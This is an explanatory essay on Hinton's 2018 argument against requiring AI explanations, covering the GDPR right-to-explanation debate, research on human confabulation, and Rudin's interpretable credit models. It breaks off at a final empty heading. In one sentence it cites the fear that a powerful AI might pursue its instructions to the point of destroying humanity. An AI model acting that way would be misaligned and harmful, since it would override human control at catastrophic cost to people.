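# Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 claim that requiring AI to explain itself would be "a complete disaster"

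## Opaque neural networks and the European right to explanation, 2016 to 2018

In December 2018 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine WIRED that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators made companies explain how their AI systems work. Hinton was then an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a researcher at Google. He had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of connection strengths, called weights. In 1986 he and two colleagues published the paper that popularised backpropagation, still the usual way to train such networks. In 2012 he and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field switched to their approach, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

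Hinton made the remark in the first year of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that many people believed contained a "right to explanation", meaning a right to learn why an automated decision about them turned out as it did. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law contained this right, and computer scientists disagreed about whether a neural network could satisfy it.

### How a network learns, and why its weights are not reasons

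A bank might use a neural network to predict who will repay a loan. The network receives the applicant's details as numbers, such as income, debts and years at the current address. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, unit *j* computes *h*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ), where the *x*ᵢ are the inputs, the *w*ᵢⱼ the weights, *b*ⱼ the constant and *f* the function. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and after several layers the network produces a single number, which the bank interprets as the chance of repayment.

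The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program then makes predictions for past loans whose outcomes the bank knows and measures the error, *E*, of each one. Backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. The program then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, replacing *w* with *w* − η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where the small number η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times. No engineer picks the final values, and there may be "millions that interact in complex, unanticipated ways", according to IAPP's *The privacy pros guide to explainability in machine learning*.

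The bank's engineers can print out every weight in this so-called black box, but the weights are hard to interpret. In a simple linear model, which adds a fixed amount to the score for each pound of income and subtracts a fixed amount for each pound of debt, the weight on debt shows how much another pound of debt lowers any applicant's score. In a network, the same debt figure feeds hundreds of units, the function *f* switches some of them off for one applicant but not for the next, and later layers mix the results again. A weight of 0.37 in the fourth layer therefore means nothing by itself, and extra debt may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another.

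Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, asked "what hope is there of explaining the weights learned in a multilayer neural net". Following the researcher Jenna Burrell, they distinguished this problem from corporate secrecy and the public's inability to read code, which people confuse with it. Disclosure would end secrecy and better education might help people read code, but neither would reduce the mismatch between mathematics in thousands of dimensions and the way people reason.

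### One refused loan

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) used credit scoring to distinguish explanations of a system from explanations of its decisions. An explanation of the system covers the kinds of data it uses, its general logic, the purpose of the score and how a low score affects the interest rate. A bank can provide all of this before anyone applies. An explanation of a decision to refuse an applicant covers her own score, the data that counted in her case and how much each item counted. The bank can normally provide this only after the refusal.

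In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) compared the answer "the algorithm said no" to telling a child "because I said so" when she asks for a second piece of candy. That may be the reason, but it gives her no insight into how the decision was made.

A decision can have a useful explanation even when nobody can explain the system that made it. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018) gave the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have made an offer at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. To find one, the bank varies the income figure and reruns the system until the decision changes, without having to interpret the model's weights.

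### What the GDPR contains

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced a 1995 directive and applied from 25 May 2018. The directive had worked through separate national laws, but the regulation bound companies directly, wherever they were, if they processed the personal data of people in the EU. Goodman and Flaxman noted that fines could reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater. People had worried little about the old directive's rules on automated decisions, but they read the new ones closely because so much money was at stake.

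Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision when a contract makes it necessary, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article does not contain the word "explanation".

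Articles 13 to 15 require a company that makes decisions covered by Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company must provide this without being asked when it obtains the data. Article 15 lets the person request it.

The General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs of its preamble. The safeguards listed there include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law's articles but are not binding by themselves.

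### The dispute over the text

Goodman and Flaxman first claimed that the new law would "effectively create" a right to explanation, under which a user could ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about her. They were writing for computer scientists, so they said little about the legal argument and more about what would count as an adequate explanation. At a minimum, they thought, it should show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that one could tell which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. They expected large difficulties for industry and called them "good problems to have". Techdirt's *Activists Cheer On EU's 'Right To An Explanation' For Algorithmic Decisions* asked how the right would work "When There's Nothing To Explain".

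Wachter and colleagues replied that no such right existed. Article 22 does not include an explanation in its list of safeguards. Recital 71 has almost the same list with an explanation added, but the European Court of Justice had held that a recital "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The omission from Article 22 also looked deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested the recital instead, and the final text followed the Council. Companies must meet their duties under Articles 13 and 14 when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. In Article 15, too, they found only a right to learn how the system works in general, which they called a "right to be informed".

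Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to give stronger protection. They complained that it risked "being toothless" and proposed changes to it.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both earlier papers had passed too quickly over the most important words, "meaningful information" about the logic of a decision. They argued that if a company must give a person this information, she has a right to explanation, whatever anyone calls it. The information had to be meaningful to someone without technical training, and as a practical test, it should at least let her use her other rights, for example by helping her work out whether she has a discrimination claim or grounds to contest the decision. They were scathing about the title of the paper by Wachter and colleagues. They expected the first company in court to cite that title, although the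 paper's text accepted a right to one kind of explanation.

Selbst and Powles also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs produce the same output, and it has no special rules for particular cases. A complete explanation of the system, together with the applicant's data, therefore already explains her refusal. This is logically correct, but it helps the applicant less than it seems to, because the bank's only complete account of a neural network is its list of weights. Running her data through the weights reproduces the refusal without giving a reason for it. Selbst and Powles conceded in a footnote that machine-learning systems of the time were often not explainable in either sense.

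Wachter and colleagues have the stronger argument that the legislators did not create a binding right to have individual decisions explained, and the drafting history strongly supports them. But that history does not settle how much "meaningful information" a person can demand under Article 15 after a refusal, and Selbst and Powles's reading gives those words some practical effect. Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, argued that scholars should look instead to the national data protection authorities, which now had the power to investigate and fine, and whose guidance treated the right as real, if perhaps short of a complete individual explanation. The authorities did not ask for a network's weights. In the draft guidance that Selbst and Powles quoted, they said that the categories of data a company used would generally be more relevant than "a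 complex mathematical explanation". Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, feared that the search for a right to explanation was "at best distracting". Only in February 2025 did the EU's Court of Justice rule that people are entitled to an explanation of how a decision about them was reached, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, 2025).

### "Making deep learning illegal"

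Little of this subtlety reached the wider debate. In January 2018 Pedro Domingos, a University of Washington professor and author of the popular AI book *The Master Algorithm*, tweeted that from 25 May the EU would "require algorithms to explain their output, making deep learning illegal" (as reproduced by Data Science Central). Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) collected the replies. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the rule would also make human intelligence, "which is unexplainable", illegal. Hinton drew much the same comparison eleven months later. Thomas Dinsmore, of the software company Cloudera, replied that a right to explanation had existed for years, and that a duty to explain decisions need not dictate how data scientists train their models.

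Domingos had a better argument than the tweet. On the day the law took effect, Synced's *GDPR Explanation vs AI Performance?* (2018) quoted him as saying he would rather be diagnosed by an algorithm that is 90 percent accurate and explains nothing than by one that is 80 percent accurate and explains itself. Other people might make a different choice, so he asked, "Why should the government impose the same one on everyone?" His figures were illustrative, but his concern had some basis. Data Science Central reported that American regulators already held lenders and insurers to the simplest regressions and decision trees, because people can follow them.

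The tweet was wrong as a prediction about the GDPR. The law would have made deep learning illegal only if it contained a binding right to have each decision explained, that right required an account of the model's internal workings, and it covered most uses of deep learning. The first condition was disputed, the second had hardly any support in the text, and the third was plainly false, since Article 22 concerns decisions with serious effects that no human takes part in. It does not cover machine translation, and it probably does not cover Domingos's own example if a doctor reviews the diagnosis and can overrule it. Selbst and Powles did accept the principle that frightened him, which is that companies may not use a technology for a purpose if it cannot deliver what the law demands there.

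### What the law wants from an explanation

A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had already considered whether a neural network could provide such an explanation. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) first examined when American law requires people to explain themselves, and found that it does so less often than one might think. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone is strictly liable, regardless of why it chose the design. They found that society generally demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when there is some remedy if it was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect that it was.

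When the law does demand one, the content is fairly uniform. The explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different-looking ones the same?

All of these questions can be answered without examining the network's weights. The group argued that an explanation of an AI's decision does not require tracing bits through the machine, just as an explanation from a person does not require tracing signals through neurons. If the applicant suspects that the bank refused her partly because of her race, an investigator can resubmit her application with only the race changed. A different decision is evidence that race mattered, which is all the law requires, and the bank does not have to reveal its trade secrets.

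The group defined this formally. For an input *x*, the AI system gives a prediction *ŷ*. A separate explanation system supplies a human-readable rule, which gives a prediction *ỹ* for the same input. The explanation is faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree for *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly. A regulator could count how often they agree, and could require explanations only in some proportion of cases or in some contexts.

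This approach has gaps, several of which the group named. Resubmitting an application with a different race shows nothing if the system isn't given race but infers it from shopping habits, so a company has to collect the sensitive data to test for proxies. A camera image contains no entry for "gender" that an investigator could change. Someone must also decide in advance which terms the system's explanations can use, and lawsuits tend to depend on terms that nobody anticipated. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) raised a more general worry about using simple models to explain opaque ones: the explanation "inherently differs from the way the AI system actually operates", and it may hide something important. Doshi-Velez and colleagues did not build such a system for a bank, and admitted that there was little data on what one would cost.

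The group found that people and AI systems each have advantages in explaining decisions. A doctor who gave no reasons at the time can still give them if a patient sues, without having prepared to, whereas an AI system can do so only if its designers planned for it and stored the necessary records. But the doctor's account may be inaccurate, and social pressure may distort both the account and the decision. An AI system can store its inputs and steps exactly, and anyone with access can rerun the case. The group concluded that, for the time being, an AI system should have to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. They thought a lower standard would let companies use AI to avoid accountability, while a higher one would be expensive and sometimes reduce accuracy. They saw no sense, for example, in requiring a toaster to explain why it judged the bread ready.

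They acknowledged that some systems might make fewer errors if not required to explain their decisions. In such cases, they suggested, society might prefer to monitor the results and check that the errors do not fall on protected groups. But for loans, they thought a slightly less accurate system might be acceptable if it let people verify that it does not discriminate. Statistics can show that a lender treats women worse than men on average, but they cannot establish whether it wronged a particular applicant.

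## The December 2018 interview and the comparison with people

Like the Harvard group, Hinton compared AI with people, but he concluded that regulators should not insist on explanations at all.

Hinton made the claim in Wired's *Google’s AI Guru Wants Computers to Think More Like Brains* (2018), an edited interview published on 12 December. The interviewer had met him the week before in Montreal, at a G7 conference on AI. After they discussed autonomous weapons, the interviewer asked what people should look out for in everyday uses of AI, such as software that makes decisions in social services or health care. Hinton replied that he was an expert on getting the technology to work, "not an expert on social policy". But he thought his technical knowledge was relevant to whether regulators should insist that companies explain how their AI systems work, and he said this would be "a complete disaster".

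His first example was hiring. He said an employer relies partly on things that can be measured and partly on gut feelings, and has no idea how the gut feelings arise. Asking for an explanation forces the employer to "make up a story". He then described a neural network that has learned about a billion numbers from its training data and decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. If there were a simple rule for spotting pedestrians, he argued, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

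The interviewer asked how people could know when to trust such a system. Hinton answered that regulators should judge it by how it performs, running experiments to see whether it is biased and whether it is likely to kill fewer people than a person would. He thought the public had more or less accepted this for self-driving cars.

Neither Hinton nor the interviewer mentions the GDPR in the published text. Taken literally, his words cover even the general account of a system's logic that the GDPR already required. His examples suggest he was thinking of something much more demanding, an account of how the network arrives at its answers.

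### The handwritten 2

Hinton had already made this case in 2017, when he argued that developers of neural networks cannot tell regulators exactly how the systems work, according to PYMNTS's *Google Predicts AI Will Be An Issue For Regulators*. In September 2018, his *Deep Learning* introduced the technology to doctors in the medical journal JAMA.

*A recipe to save lives*, a University of Toronto article about that piece, contains Hinton's best illustration. He wrote a "2" on a sheet of paper and said, "Explain what is it about this that makes it a two". People will name some features if pushed, he said, but he can show them other 2s that have none of those features. He thought radiologists were in the same position when they read a scan.

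Hinton's experience of medicine also helps explain why he cared so much about results. His first wife had died of ovarian cancer, and his second wife had another form of cancer. He complained that when several radiologists track an irregular tumour over some months, each may measure it differently, which makes real changes hard to notice. A computer would at least measure it consistently.

### The argument in steps

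With one assumption added that Hinton left unstated, his argument is this:

1. People cannot explain how they make most of their decisions, and if pressed they make up a story.
2. Society lets them decide anyway, and judges them by how well they do.
3. Neural networks cannot explain their decisions either, because what they have learned is spread over a billion numbers that no simple rule can replace.
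4. AI should not have to meet a standard that people do not meet (the unstated assumption).
5. Regulators should therefore judge AI by its performance and not require it to explain itself.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls reasoning of this kind the equal opacity argument.

Hinton moves between explaining a system and explaining a single decision. The rule he objects to would require an explanation of a system, but his examples are about decisions, such as why an employer chose a particular applicant or why the network detected a pedestrian in a particular image. His evidence is about systems again, since it shows only that no short rule picks out every pedestrian or every 2. A single result can still have an explanation, as the refused loan did. Someone who reads a mark as a 2 and not a 7 may point to the stroke along the bottom, even though other 2s lack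 it. An engineer can cover parts of the photograph one at a time and see when the network stops detecting a pedestrian. If covering the person makes no difference but covering the zebra crossing does, she has found a serious fault without needing a theory of pedestrians.

One attraction of his alternative, performance-based regulation, is that a company cannot explain away a bad accident record. Tests can also reveal bias in a system that nobody can explain, as Da Silva (2023) points out in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, citing a 2019 study that did so. But regulators can only measure performance where they can find out the right answer. They can count crashes and check diagnoses against biopsies. Hiring, Hinton's own example, is one of the harder cases for his proposal, because an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done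 the job, so nobody can count its mistaken rejections.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have a good deal of evidence for Hinton's claim about people. The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether it might have influenced them.

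Confabulation, a term from the study of patients with brain damage, means sincerely giving a reason for one's behaviour that was not its cause. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson as having shown that healthy people "routinely confabulate". The stocking experiment alone cannot support "routinely", because the pairs were identical and any shopper who justified a choice by saying one pair was better was bound to be wrong. Job applicants do differ, so a reason given for hiring one of them could be correct.

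*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different women, and chose the more attractive face. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times with each participant, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter counting people who later said they had suspected something. When they did not notice a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that were not in the photograph they had chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whom Peters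 quotes, concluded from such studies that "unbiased assessments would score humans similarly" to deep neural networks.

That is a lot to conclude from quick judgements of strangers' faces, which hardly anyone makes for carefully considered reasons. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen came closer to Hinton's example in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), which reports three experiments on hiring. In one, participants considered male and female applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and the researchers varied which strength the man had. Participants tended to favour the man, and they rated education as more important to the job when the man had it. They adjusted their idea of a good police chief to fit the candidate they preferred, rather than judging the woman less qualified on paper. For a professorship in women's studies, the adjustment favoured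 women.

This is the kind of made-up story Hinton described, and it is worse than he suggested because it conceals discrimination. But Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex. So a demand for reasons can improve a decision if it comes early enough.

People also overestimate how well they understand the decisions of others. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, described work by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues on why the public worries about opaque algorithms but not about opaque judges, recruiters and doctors. Participants rated how well they understood how a person or an algorithm makes a certain kind of decision, tried to explain it, then rated their understanding again. Their confidence fell further when the decision-maker was a person.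 Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that other people decide the same way, but are less willing to assume this about an algorithm. The findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that human decisions are transparent, though they do not show that human and AI decisions are equally opaque.

Hinton said that people cannot explain "most" of what they do, and he is probably right if one counts every face they recognise and every sentence they finish. In a later interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he used the example of a writer choosing the next word, and said more carefully that the story one makes up afterwards probably has "some element of truth but definitely not the whole story". In law, people are seldom asked to explain how they recognise a face, but they are asked to explain refusals, dismissals and criminal sentences,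 for which they often have rules to follow and time to think. A recruiter who says she turned down a driver because he had no licence is usually telling the truth.

### Whether the same standard should apply to AI

If Hinton is right about people, it might make sense to treat AI the same way. The fullest case for doing so appeared three months before his interview, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence that human decisions are hard to explain and argued that some proposed rules for AI demand too much, perhaps because their supporters had too flattering a view of people.

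Zerilli and colleagues still wanted explanations of AI decisions, but they preferred the kind people give for their own decisions to accounts of a system's "architectural innards". They relied on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims while ignoring the machinery underneath. A manager does this when she says she hired someone because he had run a warehouse before.

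Holding people and AI to a single standard does not lead to Hinton's conclusion. It rules out a demand for the billion numbers, as the Harvard group had already argued. But a hiring committee does give some reasons, and *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) offers typical ones, such as one candidate's unconvincing references or another's lack of experience. If AI did not have to provide even such reasons, it would be held to a lower standard than people are.

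Other philosophers think AI should face a higher standard. Jocelyn Maclure, whose argument Da Silva disputes, accepts that individuals are poor judges of their own reasons, but replies that important decisions are not left to individuals. He argues that courts and public bodies make up for what any one person cannot explain by holding hearings, keeping records and allowing appeals. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds to these safeguards written criteria, training about unconscious bias, and panels in place of a single decision-maker. The police chief experiment is evidence that such measures can work, since a written rule also fixes the criteria in advance. Maclure wants organisations to have a legal duty to explain automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities, and he criticises Hinton by name for supporting medical AI that cannot explain its decisions.

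Da Silva answers that institutions check AI as well. Before a diagnostic tool reaches patients, it may go through clinical trials, an ethics board, a safety regulator and a cost assessment, and the doctor who uses it must follow professional guidelines. None of these checks requires anyone to know how the tool works inside. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it helped. Da Silva imagines a tool that keeps passing strict tests on varied groups of patients, even though an analysis of its inputs suggests that it relies on strange features. He would investigate that result but leave the tool on the market. He limits his defence to lower-risk systems, and wants tougher testing and regular outside audits in return.

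This is convincing for medicine, because patient and doctor want the same thing and will often find out whether the diagnosis was right. But *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus on whether explainability is necessary nor a trend towards one. The comparison with drugs is weaker for jobs and loans, because an AI system used for these chooses between applicants, who may need to know whether it rejected them because of their race.

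Peters finds a difference in how individuals behave after giving a reason. He argues that someone who gives a reason also commits herself to acting on it, and that other people will criticise her if she doesn't. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire an equally inexperienced one the following week. Even if her reason was invented, it begins to govern what she does. Follow-up studies of choice blindness give this some support. Participants who saw the same faces again tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions, people who had unknowingly argued against their own view still leaned towards the opposite view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

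Programs that explain black-box systems have no such effect on those systems. In Peters's example, a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation program attributes its predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. A person who claimed to be judging by age might start to do so, whereas the program's explanation will remain wrong until a programmer notices.

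Peters's point helps future applicants more than one already turned down, because a stated reason that becomes true later is still false about her case. The studies also show people sticking to a choice, which is not quite the same as applying a stated reason consistently to new cases. Peters acknowledges that nobody had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent, which is enough to refute the claim that they never are.

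Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people and AI are equally opaque but denies that this settles the question, because their opacity may hide different failures. Human minds developed slowly and resemble one another, so their failures are familiar, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and may fail in ways that no person would. Investigators have learned to look for the ways a biased manager discriminates, but an AI system may discriminate in new and hidden ways. Hill also mentions the fear that a powerful AI could pursue its instructions to the point of destroying humanity, but his argument does not depend on that. The argument gives a good reason to examine AI more closely than people, but it does not show that explanations are the best way to do it. Hill himself warns that plausible explanations could disguise the danger,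 and Hinton could accept the whole argument and ask for more tests.

Tests are less useful when a system has already failed and engineers have to repair it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. An accident rate would not have revealed this flaw, so the investigators needed an explanation of how the system worked, though not of every weight in its networks.

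### Causes and justifications

Much of this dispute depends on what the question "why did you decide that?" means. It can be a request for the cause, meaning whatever in the person or machine produced the decision, or for a justification, meaning the considerations that make the decision proper. The psychological experiments show that people are often wrong about the causes of their decisions. A justification can be good or bad whatever the cause was, and other people can examine it without knowing what happened in anyone's head.

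American courts do this in discrimination cases. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the company had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic, citing his part in an illegal protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court accepted that this could be a lawful reason, but held that Green must have the chance to show that it was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable. The court did not have to find out whether the manager had thought of the protest only after deciding, because it could compare the stated reason with how the company treated other people.

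So even a made-up story is more useful than Hinton implied. Once an employer has given a reason, a rejected applicant can check whether it is true, lawful and applied to everyone. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* makes a similar point about solicitors, whose clients often take their advice without a full account of the reasoning behind it. The advice is still justifiable because the solicitor must be ready to defend it if asked.

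A bank can be made to defend an AI's decisions in the same way, and the reasons need not come from the AI. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that there is no obvious reason to prefer a decision-maker's explanation over one that other people discover. If the bank says it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, she can ask whether it lent to people who earned less. An investigator can also use the Harvard group's test and resubmit her application with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. In Peters's example, changing the recorded age but not the ethnicity would soon show that the explanation was false.

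## Replies from interpretability and symbolic-AI researchers

In December 2018, Forbes ran a round-up of experts who disagreed with Hinton. Ajit Jaokar took Hinton's side in Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*. Jaokar thought the media had overrated explainable AI, the field that builds tools to explain black-box systems, and he complained of an industry that made money by scaring people about such systems. He pointed out that most Western countries already had laws against discrimination, and that these applied to AI too. He suggested that if a bank had to explain a refused loan, it could use a second algorithm, such as a decision tree, to explain the first one's result.

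Jaokar took a milder position than Hinton, saying that transparency was important and that the need for it varied from project to project. A bank that runs a second algorithm to explain its refusals is complying with a duty to explain.

### The AI surgeon

Hinton put his case more provocatively on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI to be illegal. Domingos had used the same two figures for diagnosis in 2018.

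The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that people should talk about the 10% of patients Hinton's hypothetical AI surgeon would not cure, according to *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. If the AI had learned mostly from data on white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black people, and an average can hide this. Suppose the AI cures 94% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and 54% of everyone else. It still cures 90% overall, but the remaining tenth would do better with a human surgeon who cures 80% of every group.

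The AI surgeon and the human surgeon may also fail on different patients. If the AI struggles with unusual tumours and the human with small ones, a hospital could send each patient to whichever is better for the case, and might cure more than 90%. Hinton's question leaves out this option, which is the best one. But a hospital would discover where each surgeon fails mainly by breaking down its cure rates, as *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* accepts. Crawford objects to a crude performance test, and a better one would answer the objection.

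Peter Wang, chief executive of the software company Anaconda, thought the question was not new and made the same comparison with drugs as Da Silva. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes him with approval. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) rejects the comparison, arguing that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For instance, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) grants that an unexplained AI is no worse than an unexplained drug if only the outcome matters, but adds that an opaque system deprives patients of answers about their own treatment. Many patients would want those answers, but few would accept a ten-point lower chance of survival to get them, and Hinton was asking whether the law should make them accept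 it.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that people often have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. In her best-known paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that companies should replace black boxes with interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation directly. The paper opposes Hinton's view but is not a reply to him, because it appeared a month before his WIRED interview.

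She criticized post hoc explanations as strongly as the black boxes themselves. A post hoc explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, like the decision tree Jaokar recommended. If the simple model matched the black box in every case, the bank could use it instead. So wherever the black box is needed, its explanation must sometimes be wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is wrong. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten.

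A simple model that reproduces a program's outputs may still misrepresent how the program produced them. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores, with race as one of the factors, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a program that does not.

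The argument works well against explanations that stand in for the whole model but is weaker against counterfactuals. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have offered a loan at an income of £45,000, it can confirm this by rerunning the black box, although the statement leaves most of the model undescribed. Rudin had other objections to counterfactuals, including that they don't help a judge combine a risk score with facts the program never received. COMPAS, for example, does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspected that many judges did not know this.

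Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, companies could be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. In a later statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she wanted the rule to cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, with exceptions where people can easily check the result.

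Cynthia Rudin's proposed rule would allow Hinton's hypothetical black-box AI surgeon unless someone could build an interpretable one that was just as good. But she wrote in 2018 that, in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box.

### The FICO credit challenge

A 2018 competition gave Rudin evidence for her argument. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on borrowers and asked researchers for an explainable model that predicted who would default. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry from a team that included her.

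FICO supplied 23 facts about each borrower. The team sorted them into ten groups, such as late payments, and gave each group its own scoring table. In one table, a borrower whose "external risk estimate" is below 63 gets 1.799 points, and the table converts her total into an 81.9% risk of default on that measure alone. The risk for group *k* is *r*ₖ = σ(Σₚ *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)), where *f*ₚ is the number of points for fact *p* and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The model then multiplies each *r*ₖ by a weight, adds up the results and applies σ again to get the overall risk. Where the direction of a fact's effect was common sense, the team made the points move only in that direction, so that an improvement in a borrower's record could never count against her.

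This is a neural network with two layers, but a person can follow every number in it. For one sample borrower, it predicted a risk of 95.2%, and the two largest contributions came from late payments (1.973 points) and the age of her accounts (1.947).

The model was correct about 73.8% of the time, compared with about 73% for the best black box. This is best read as a tie, which is enough for Rudin's argument. Chen and colleagues were not surprised, because each of the 23 facts was already meaningful and a more complicated network had no useful features left to learn.

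We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* slightly exaggerates the story of the contest. In its account, the goal was to build a black box and explain it, and the Duke team "did not follow the rules". FICO described the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable, and counted Duke among the winners, along with IBM and New York University. In either account, a regulator could have required a company to explain the team's lending model in full without losing accuracy.

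One data set can't show that this is generally true of lending, but Rudin has since given a theoretical reason to expect it. In an interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she said she and her collaborators had proved that simple models do as well as complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy. Loan data are noisy because repayment depends on events that no application form can record, such as illness and job loss. So many very different models fit the data about equally well, and some of them are usually simple.

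Rudin's case for interpretable models is harder to make for images and language. She told the Senate that complex models improve computer vision, speech recognition and language generation, because these tasks start from raw data and usually have a definite answer. She thinks vision models can still be interpretable, citing ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of stored photographs and adding up the similarity scores. A person can see which comparisons decided the result, but nobody can read how the deep network calculates each score. Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, or even what that would mean.

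Rudin has a strong answer to Hinton on loan and parole decisions, but a much weaker one on Hinton's own example of a pedestrian in an image.

### The asthma patients

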